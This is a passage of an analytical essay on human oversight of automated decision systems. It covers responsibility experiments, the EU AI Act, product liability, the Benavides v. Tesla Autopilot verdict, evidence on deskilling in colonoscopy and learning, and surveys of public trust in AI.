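Participants then rated their agreement with statements on a seven-point scale. A single statement, "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", measured their own moral responsibility, and similar ones covered the system and its developer. Several other items covered whether they had caused the crash and whether they could have foreseen it.

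People who had only one option felt clearly less responsible than people who had two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. The groups with two, four or six options didn't differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between the groups. The paper is inconsistent about the AI system's responsibility. Its abstract reports no change, but its results section reports a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

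The support improved decisions only in the group with one option, which was also faster. Faas and colleagues see a dilemma, because the restriction that made the drone safer also left overseers feeling that the outcome was not their doing. They also take the results as a sign that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, provided that a meaningful choice remains.

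The last round casts doubt on that reading. Nobody could have saved the drone, yet the people with two or more options felt more responsible for the crash. The appearance of a choice may have raised their sense of responsibility, and an employer can easily supply that appearance. An office that added a second button to the caseworker's screen might make her feel worse about bad outcomes without giving her any more control. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices.

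Some of their guilt may also have a simpler explanation. People with more options made worse decisions in the earlier rounds, so they had probably crashed more drones before they reached the questionnaire and may have felt guilty about those crashes.

The participants were novices, the crashes hurt nobody, and the study didn't cover whoever had put the drone into use, who corresponds to the office's managers. It also measured how responsible people felt rather than how responsible they were. Even so, the result gives investigators a reason not to rely on an overseer's sense of guilt when deciding who was at fault.

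### Oversight duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides the duties for high-risk systems between the developer, called the provider, and the deployer. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits, so the fraud screening would very probably qualify. Robodebt might not have been covered, because the Act isn't meant to apply to software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

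Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system.

Under Article 26, the benefits office, as the deployer, would have to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the office had reason to think that the system posed a risk to people's rights, it would have to suspend it and inform the developer. It would also have to tell claimants that it was using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

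These duties fit the tracing condition well because they require the developer to explain the system's limits and the deployer to appoint someone who can act on them. The appendix that nobody noticed would be hard to defend under Article 14, as would the daily target of 60 files under Article 26. But the Act doesn't specify how much time an overseer needs or how many errors she should catch. "Necessary support" could include enough time to read a file, though a court may have to decide that.

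The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as benefits screening, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by safety rules, such as machinery.

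When the duties apply, breaking them will lead mainly to action by regulators. The Act itself gives the claimant no right to compensation, and each member state decides how far regulators can fine public authorities. The Commission proposed a separate directive on civil liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Someone harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anybody was careless. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, extends this rule explicitly to software, including AI systems. It is due to apply to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026.

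Several of its rules address Matthias's argument. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. A manufacturer that still controls the software through updates can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity would make it excessively difficult for the injured person to prove one. So the manufacturer of a learning machine may have to pay for damage that it could not have predicted. This is a fair way to share costs, because the manufacturer profits from the product and can insure against the risk, and it doesn't imply that the manufacturer deserves blame.

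The directive would still do little for the claimant. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so she could not use it to recover the missed payments or the cost of finding another flat. If the eviction caused diagnosed depression, she might have a claim for that. The claim would be against the developer, because the directive addresses defects in the product, not the cut-off or workload that the office chose.

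### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American case about a partly automated machine divided fault between the developer and the person who was supposed to supervise the machine. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

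*Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), by Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out what each side knew and could do. The driver, McGee, had pressed the accelerator, which overrode a limit of 45 miles per hour and took the car to 62. He accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. In the last five seconds before the crash, he was better able than Tesla to avoid it.

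Tesla had made its relevant choices much earlier. It told drivers in the manual to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, but its software let them activate it on a two-lane county road. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not brake or sound a warning about them.

Tesla also had records of how McGee drove. When a driver ignored enough warnings to pay attention, the car disabled Autopilot, which Tesla called a "strikeout". McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the journey that ended in the crash. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that drivers could get Autopilot back by putting the car into park and then back into drive. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer wait would have prevented the crash, but Tesla called that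 opinion speculative.

The case closely resembles that of the programmers and commanders. McGee knew that he was responsible for the driving but, by his own account, believed that the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla knew what the system couldn't do but insisted that the driving was McGee's responsibility. Stempel (2025) reported that, before the trial, Bloom ruled that McGee's admitted fault did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

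In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The law firm Hanson Bridgett gives the full awards for the victims' losses as $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla owed its own percentage of each:

0.33 × $59 million = $19.5 million

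0.33 × $70 million = $23.1 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant in the trial, according to CBT News.

In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, which she said the evidence "more than supports" (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is pending. Tesla argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports Tesla and objects that the verdict would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The plaintiffs answer that the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective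 and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

### Whether liability follows control

The shares of fault in *Benavides* match each party's control over the crash quite closely. McGee could have prevented it by looking up, and Tesla could have made it less likely by keeping Autopilot off that road or locking him out of the system for longer. The jury gave the larger share to McGee, who had the last chance to act, but still held Tesla partly responsible. If the verdict stands, a company that keeps records of its users' inattention will find it harder to argue that supervision was entirely the users' responsibility.

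The damages correspond less closely to control. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million and held Tesla one-third responsible for them, but Tesla has to pay nearly twice that amount because the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. One question on appeal is whether that $200 million is too much.

Under the new European directive, victims of a similar crash could claim full compensation from the manufacturer of a defective car, even if someone else, such as a careless driver, also contributed to the harm. The manufacturer could then try to recover a share from the driver. This matches liability to actual control less closely than the Florida rule does, but victims can be fully compensated even if the driver can't pay.

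Liability and control are furthest apart in the benefits office. The managers have the most control, but product liability doesn't cover their choices, and the AI Act's duties don't apply yet and may carry no fine for a public body. The claimant could sue under the GDPR if the office had infringed it, for example by breaching Article 22, or seek compensation from the state under her country's rules. Either way, she would usually first have to show that the office broke the law. If it made an honest mistake within the rules, she may get her missed payments back but nothing for the flat.

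A legislature could fix much of this by making the office compensate anyone whose payments it wrongly stops, including for consequences such as eviction, without proof of fault. The office could no longer avoid liability by blaming the developer or the caseworker, and it would have a reason to pay for careful review. If wrongful stops led to 20 evictions a year and each cost the office £10,000, it would save money by hiring caseworkers who could prevent them for less than £200,000 a year.

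The weakness of this rule is that taxpayers would pay, as they did for Robodebt, while the managers who set the cut-off would lose nothing. The office should also have to publish the number and cost of its wrongful stops every year and name the manager who approved the cut-off, so that the manager could not claim ignorance the following year.

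## Whether delegation erodes skill and what preserves it

To prevent wrongful stops, an office needs caseworkers who can judge a claim for themselves, and it will need them even more if it ever switches the software off. The second promise is that caseworkers will still have this skill. Experienced caseworkers may lose it (deskilling), and new recruits may never acquire it (never-skilling). Either group may also fail to notice when a correctly applied rule treats somebody badly.

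Researchers have studied deskilling most closely in colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. Clinics routinely record the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, so a fall in the rate matters.

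### A fall in detection in Poland

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the centres introduced the software with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience.

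They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the software arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

It is less clear that AI caused the fall. The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found about 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded, and the centres hadn't recorded why more than a third of patients needed the examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that Budzyń and colleagues don't report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

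The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the change was not statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, stayed the same. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), these results are hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, they would fit a doctor who had begun to overlook small adenomas, and advanced ones are so rare that the study could easily have missed a change in them.

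Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the study's findings. One may be a heavier workload, which could have led endoscopists to look less carefully. The study covers 795 colonoscopies from before the software arrived and 1,382 from afterwards, with and without AI, even though the later figure excludes the first 100 at each centre.

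The study also has no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) uses this comparison to define deskilling, which occurs when people who lose access to an algorithm decide worse than if they had never had it. Data from a few similar centres without the software would have shown whether detection fell there too that winter.

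### No clear change in Norway

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total. Six were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies each, and seven were not. Yuichi Mori worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, so the different results don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

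The Norwegian study counted examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 mm across. This avoids the wait for a laboratory to identify the growth, but it depends on the endoscopist's estimate of its size. It also leaves out the smallest adenomas, so if an endoscopist stopped noticing 3 mm adenomas, the decline could show up in the Polish measure but not in the Norwegian one.

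| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| Unaided work compared | Before AI, and on AI-free days after its introduction | Before AI, and after its removal |
| What counted as a find | An adenoma or cancer of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Detection before AI | 28.4% | Experienced 28.3%, inexperienced 31.9% |
| Later unaided detection | 22.4% | Experienced 27.2%, inexperienced 36.3% |

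The rise in the detection rate among inexperienced endoscopists mostly reflects a change in who did the examinations rather than learning. Three of the seven performed very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and their detection rates had started below average. If all seven had kept their original rates, the group's rate would still have risen to about 35.8%, because those with higher rates did more of the examinations.

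Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, where 1 means no change. The lower end of that interval is easier to judge as a detection rate. A rate of 28.3% corresponds to odds of 0.283/0.717 = 0.395. Then:

0.395 × 0.76 = 0.300

0.300/(1 + 0.300) = 23.1%

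So the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of about two. For the inexperienced group, the range is from a loss of about five points to a gain of nearly seven. A true loss of three points would fit both the Norwegian intervals and the Polish one.

The published odds ratios for the last phase don't adjust for the patients' age or their reason for the examination. The inexperienced endoscopists saw older patients in that phase, and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes should have made polyps more common, so a steady result could hide some loss of skill. The experienced endoscopists saw fewer patients having check-ups after earlier polyps or cancer, which would make polyps less common and could make their skill look lower than it was.

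The two studies also tested different situations, since the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once people stop using the software. Perhaps the Polish endoscopists were paying less attention on days without AI, rather than losing skill. According to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), the Polish researchers think AI can leave clinicians "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work unaided.

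For the benefits office, the Polish study is the better guide to what happens during a software crash, and the Norwegian study is the better guide to what happens after the office cancels the contract.

Experienced endoscopists in Norway found no more polyps with the software than without it, and its alerts irritated some of them. They may never have relied on it much. If so, the trial can't show what happens to people who do.

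### Japan and the published letters

Okumura and colleagues followed Japanese endoscopists for three years while they worked both with and without AI. Their unaided detection didn't decline, and those who were good at finding adenomas got better. Pedersen and colleagues point out that people may improve over three years anyway, which makes the software's effect hard to isolate.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that in the same data, endoscopists found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients without AI and only 0.7% with it. They suggest that the software may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answers that the numbers were small, at 31 cancers against 16, and that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so software that mainly helps with small growths should have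 made little difference to finding them. The team thinks the two groups of patients probably differed in ways nobody had measured. That seems the likelier explanation, but a steady detection rate still doesn't guarantee that endoscopists are finding the growths that matter most.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". An endoscopist who trusts the software to spot growths may spend more effort on exposing hidden parts of the bowel, which is also useful. They consider this unsafe only if institutions stop maintaining the skills people need when the software is missing or wrong. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less across the image when they had AI. They take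 this as a sign that people wait for the software's marker instead of searching for themselves.

Budzyń and colleagues replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, and asked for proper trials. They also raised a possible problem for AI research in general. In a trial that compares colonoscopy with and without AI, the endoscopists working without it may already have lost some skill from using it on other days, which would make the trial overstate how much AI improves on the care patients used to get.

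### When a gain with AI outweighs a loss without it

Even if the Polish loss is real, patients may be better off overall. Suppose AI adds *g* percentage points to the detection rate when it is present, and having used it costs *l* points when it is absent. If it is absent in a share *a* of examinations, the average change from the time before AI is:

(1 − *a*)*g* − *al*

This is positive as long as:

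*a* < *g*/(*g* + *l*)

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, found that the detection rate at a Chinese hospital rose from 27.31% to 29.49% after it introduced AI, so *g* is about 2.2. Taking *l* = 6 from the Polish study gives 2.2/8.2, or 27%. If AI were absent in more than 27% of examinations, it would do more harm than good. Because *g* and *l* come from different studies in different countries, the 27% figure illustrates the method and shouldn't guide any hospital.

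On these figures, a hospital whose software fails on one day in a hundred has little reason to worry. But the Polish centres did not use AI in 47% of the colonoscopies analysed after its introduction. With *g* = 2.2 and *l* = 6, their overall detection rate would have been about 1.7 points lower than before they had the software.

The threshold is very sensitive to both numbers. It falls from 58% to 17% as the loss rises from 1.6 points to 10.5, the two ends of the Polish confidence interval. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. That eight-point gain would put the threshold at 57%. But if the unaided endoscopists in those trials had already lost six points through using AI, the real gain would be only two points and the threshold would drop to 25%. Zhou thinks it is hard to tell whether they had lost skill without knowing which of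 them had used AI before. At her own institution, detection was no better with AI than without it, and with no gain, any loss of skill would make AI use harmful overall.

The formula also holds only if a miss does the same harm whether or not the software is running. A clinic can often postpone a colonoscopy until the software works again, but a hospital can't postpone reading the scan of someone with a head injury. If a miss during an outage is ten times as harmful as one that AI prevents, the threshold becomes 2.2/(2.2 + 60), or about 3.5%.

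Bainbridge's irony of automation applies here too, because people whose software rarely fails get little practice for when it does. Three months of data from Poland can't show how much skill people would lose over ten years.

### Pilots and accountants

Older kinds of automation provide some evidence on whether delegation erodes skill. In 2014, the psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks.

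Budzyń and colleagues cite research by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that automation has weakened pilots' manual skills. This may not conflict with Casner's finding, because "reasonably well" allows for some decline. Casner's study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who had flown for years without automation, so it can't measure how much skill pilots had lost to automation.

The accountants studied by Tapani Rinta-Kahila had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Lenharo's report of the 2018 study. The system had done these tasks for them for years, while pilots still land planes and the Polish endoscopists still worked unaided on many days. Lack of practice may be why the accountants forgot so much, though the three groups differ in too many ways for a firm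 comparison.

If caseworkers resemble Casner's pilots, they will still know how to open a file and enter a decision after years of using the software, but they may lose the ability to see which of 90 bank entries deserves a second look.

### Learning with the answer at hand

A recruit who has never assessed a claim has no skill to lose, so studies of experts provide little evidence about never-skilling, the failure to develop a skill in the first place. Experiments on learning are more relevant, although most last less than an hour.

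*When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a school experiment that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published in 2025. Nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutor version designed to guide them through problems, or with no AI. During practice, the chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group.

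*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the most discussed trial with professionals. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished only about two minutes faster, which was not a statistically significant difference (InfoQ, 2026). The study came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding assistants and so had no commercial reason to want this result. Anthropic notes that the gap in quiz scores was widest on debugging, or working out why a program fails, which engineers also need to do when they check a program that an AI has written.

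*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects after only about 15 minutes. In the first experiment, adults recruited online solved 12 fraction problems, and some of these adults had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had been given GPT-5 got 57% right, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped more.

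The first experiment probably overstated that gap. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. A second experiment tested everyone before they had any help, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping no longer was.

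People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers scored lowest, at 65%. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications scored 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may simply have been more motivated. The people who did worse had probably missed some practice and become less willing to make an effort, particularly as there was no penalty for wrong answers. They are unlikely to have forgotten how to multiply fractions in a quarter of an hour.

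Missing practice also most likely explains the results of *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 55 students. Right after the session, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. But the students without AI had also spent nearly twice as long on one task. A fairer test would let the AI group spend the time they saved on further practice.

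Other studies have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying did better on a later test without it, and part of the gain remained a week later. They were also more likely to break the rules of the test, but there was still a gain of 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations after the researchers excluded students who had done so. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) adds that the gains went mainly to students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Students who had it write text for them did not keep their gains once they could no longer use it.

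The most encouraging evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of 5,172 customer-support agents at a firm that introduced an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, and agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained the most. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it kept some of their improvement, so they had apparently learned from its suggestions. Tsipursky cautions that the outages are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would be, and that the study covers one kind of work at one firm.

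Tsipursky suggests that an agent who edits a suggested reply, sees how the customer reacts and then handles the next chat gets useful feedback, while a student who copies a solution gets none. This explanation fits most of the results, but no experiment has tested it directly. If it is right, caseworkers in a benefits office would be at risk of losing skill, because they may never hear whether a claimant was honest after they approve a flag.

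An office would also find never-skilling harder to notice than deskilling. *AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that deskilling is visible because people start to fail assessments they used to pass. A recruit who has always worked with the software has no earlier results to compare. Comparing older and younger staff isn't conclusive either. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts practise differently from older ones, but its tests don't show that AI is the reason.

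### Losing moral judgement

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that moral judgement is a skill too. People develop it by dealing with many real cases, through which they learn when to be lenient, whom to believe and what they owe to someone in trouble. If machines take over those cases, people may get worse at moral decisions, a decline she called "moral deskilling". She thought technology could also help people develop moral skill.

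Suppose a widower failed to report a change in his income in the month his wife died. The software correctly finds that he was overpaid benefits, but the rules let the office waive the debt in exceptional circumstances. A caseworker who has met grieving claimants before may recognise that this is such a case. No formula could list every exceptional circumstance in advance. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make this point about soldiers. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy fighter and still miss a morally important reason not to shoot. They think people can responsibly use systems they don't fully understand, provided that training has given them good character and judgement.

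Vallor's argument is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than for the loss of technical skill. None of the experiments on colonoscopy, coding or mathematics measured moral judgement, and it is unclear how they could have. A laboratory can check an endoscopist's findings, but people disagree about whether the widower should repay the money.

Practice doesn't guarantee good moral judgement either. The American judges who used their discretion more harshly against Black defendants were well practised. A caseworker who has heard a thousand excuses may become more suspicious instead of wiser. If software dealt with the straightforward claims, she might have more time for the widower, but new recruits would have to start with the hardest cases, without the easier ones from which their colleagues learned what an ordinary claim looks like.

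The loss would also be hard to detect. An office that audits only whether decisions followed the rules would find nothing wrong with demanding the widower's money. Staff noticed what was wrong with Robodebt partly because they had handled such cases themselves, and a later generation of staff might lack that experience.

### What might preserve skill

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews the medical evidence and is cautious about whether relying on AI harms doctors' performance, because the evidence that it does comes from single or weakly designed studies. The proposed remedies have been tested even less, and Yuichi Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

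The obvious way to preserve skill is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled "AI-off" periods, in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of how well people perform with and without the system. But the Polish endoscopists already worked without AI in nearly half of their colonoscopies, and their unaided detection still fell. If the software caused the fall, alternating between AI and unaided work was not enough to prevent it. The endoscopists in Okumura's study also alternated but kept their skill, so the evidence conflicts.

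Feedback might determine whether practice preserves skill, because people learn little from practice if they never find out what they missed. If the benefits office had its caseworkers assess a batch of claims unaided each month, it could use claims that investigators have already resolved and then show the caseworkers the answers. This would take some time, but mistakes would not harm any claimant.

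Another proposal is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Sánchez recommends that doctors form their own hypotheses first, but says the benefits are untested. Research on automation bias suggests deciding first would make people less likely to follow a wrong answer. It should also help preserve skill, because people have to do the thinking each time, but whether it does so over several years is unknown. Deciding first takes about as long as working without AI, which removes much of the reason for using the software. It also doesn't suit colonoscopy, where the AI's marker appears while the endoscopist is still searching, unless the endoscopist inspects each part of the bowel once without AI and again with it.

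The evidence is best for tutoring designs, because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to them. The guided tutor avoided the harm caused by the ordinary chatbot, but students who used the tutor did no better on the exam than students without AI. The findings on hints and explanations point the same way but are weaker, because people chose how to use the AI. A school or employer can therefore reasonably prefer tools that guide learners over tools that give them answers, but nobody has shown that the same design keeps an expert's skills fresh.

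Making help slightly harder to get may also change people's habits. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for less help when it was harder to get. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. The difference may partly reflect who chose to ask, so it doesn't prove that restricting help improves learning.

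### Protecting junior work

Employers usually start by automating the simple tasks that juniors learn from. Rinta-Kahila expects the next generation of programmers to understand the foundations of coding less well if they lack hands-on experience, and worries that the same will happen in accounting and law. If nobody does the junior work, employers will eventually run out of people who can do the senior work or check the system.

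Training a recruit costs an employer money now, and the recruit may leave for a rival that has trained nobody. Each firm therefore has a reason to automate its junior tasks and hire experienced staff from elsewhere, which works only until there are too few experienced staff to hire. Professional bodies can prevent this shortage by requiring a minimum number of unaided cases for a licence. For colonoscopy, they could draw on research cited by Pedersen and colleagues, which found that trainees need about 325 examinations of men and 539 of women to reach adequate detection.

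Reserving work for junior staff to learn on may take only a small share of claims. Suppose the benefits office handles 100,000 claims and loses two experienced caseworkers each year. If each replacement has to assess 500 claims unaided during training, the office needs to set aside 1,000 claims, or 1% of the total. Paying someone to supervise the trainees would cost more than setting aside the claims.

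This training shouldn't lead to worse decisions for claimants. If the software is more accurate than a beginner, the recruit can assess a claim without seeing the software's output while the office decides it in the usual way. The recruit then compares their assessment with the office's decision and discusses any differences with a supervisor. Nobody appears to have tested this arrangement over a whole career, and the customer-support study suggests that recruits may learn some things faster with AI suggestions. A sensible office would try both methods with different groups of recruits and test them all without the software after a year.

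### Which skills are worth keeping

Practice time is limited, and people have happily let many skills go. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre put one side of the argument as "who cares if more cancer is identified". The same expert suggested in reply that a biased, unsupervised system could make its own mistakes on a massive scale.

Keeping the old way of working to preserve skill could harm patients. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial in which AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced the work of reading scans by 44%. It would be wrong to miss the additional cancers to keep radiologists in practice. But less reading also means less practice, so a screening service that uses AI should spend some of the time it saves on training.

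A skill is worth protecting if someone could be seriously harmed before anyone could relearn it or find a person who has it. A caseworker could relearn in a morning how to calculate a weekly payment from a published table, so the office can let caseworkers lose that skill. Judging whether a claimant has hidden income is worth protecting because it takes years to learn, and a family would need its rent money long before then.

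People also need the skills to tell when a system is wrong. An engineer who forgets the exact commands of a programming library can look them up, but if she can't debug, she can't tell whether the AI's program works. A manager who no longer understands claims well enough to question the developer's accuracy figure likewise can't tell whether the system works. Van de Sande and colleagues' idea of skill reallocation is therefore reasonable for an endoscopist who has moved on to exposing hidden parts of the bowel, as long as someone at the clinic can still recognise a growth the software missed.

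## Whether human control earns public trust

Claimants know even less than the managers do about whether the software works, so they have to decide how far to trust the office that uses it. The third promise is that human control gives them a reason to trust the office. This assumes that keeping a person in control makes people trust an automated system more, and that this trust makes them more willing to accept its use.

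The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long objected to treating trust as a goal in itself. In *A Question of Trust*, her Reith Lectures of 2002, and in later work, she argued that people need to place their trust well, by trusting those who are competent, honest and reliable and refusing to trust those who aren't. If a benefits office stops many honest people's payments, claimants are better off distrusting it, because they will then read its letters closely and appeal. Raising trust is therefore not enough for human control to earn it. Human control also has to make the office more trustworthy, and claimants have to be able to tell that it has.

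### What people say they want

In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 US adults, eight in ten thought the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, and Democrats and Republicans largely agreed (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But respondents could call several goals important, so they didn't have to give up accuracy or money to get human control.

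"Human control" is also vague. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that tech leaders had been warning that AI might outsmart humans. Some respondents may have been thinking of that risk rather than of a caseworker who can overrule an automated flag.

Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*. In June 2025, 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, up from 55% a year earlier, and 57% felt they had little or no control over whether it is used there. Yet 70% thought AI should play at least a small role in searching for fraud in government benefits claims. So most people don't seem to object to the kind of software the benefits office bought, but the survey doesn't show what they would let it do with a suspicious claim.

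Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide without human supervision who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or who goes first for a medical procedure. This supports the demand for human control. But between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, said AI shouldn't be used at all, so human supervision would not be enough to make it acceptable to about half the public.

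The largest survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. The fieldwork took place between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped to fund the survey, but the university team ran it independently. Although 54% of respondents were wary of trusting AI systems, 72% accepted their use. Respondents had more confidence in AI's technical ability than in its safety, security or effect on society.

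These figures give some support to the second step of the causal claim, because acceptance was higher where trust was higher. In advanced economies 39% trusted AI and 65% accepted it, while in emerging economies 57% trusted it and 84% accepted it. But countries differ in many other ways. Acceptance was also at least 26 percentage points higher than trust in both groups, so many people evidently accept AI without trusting it.

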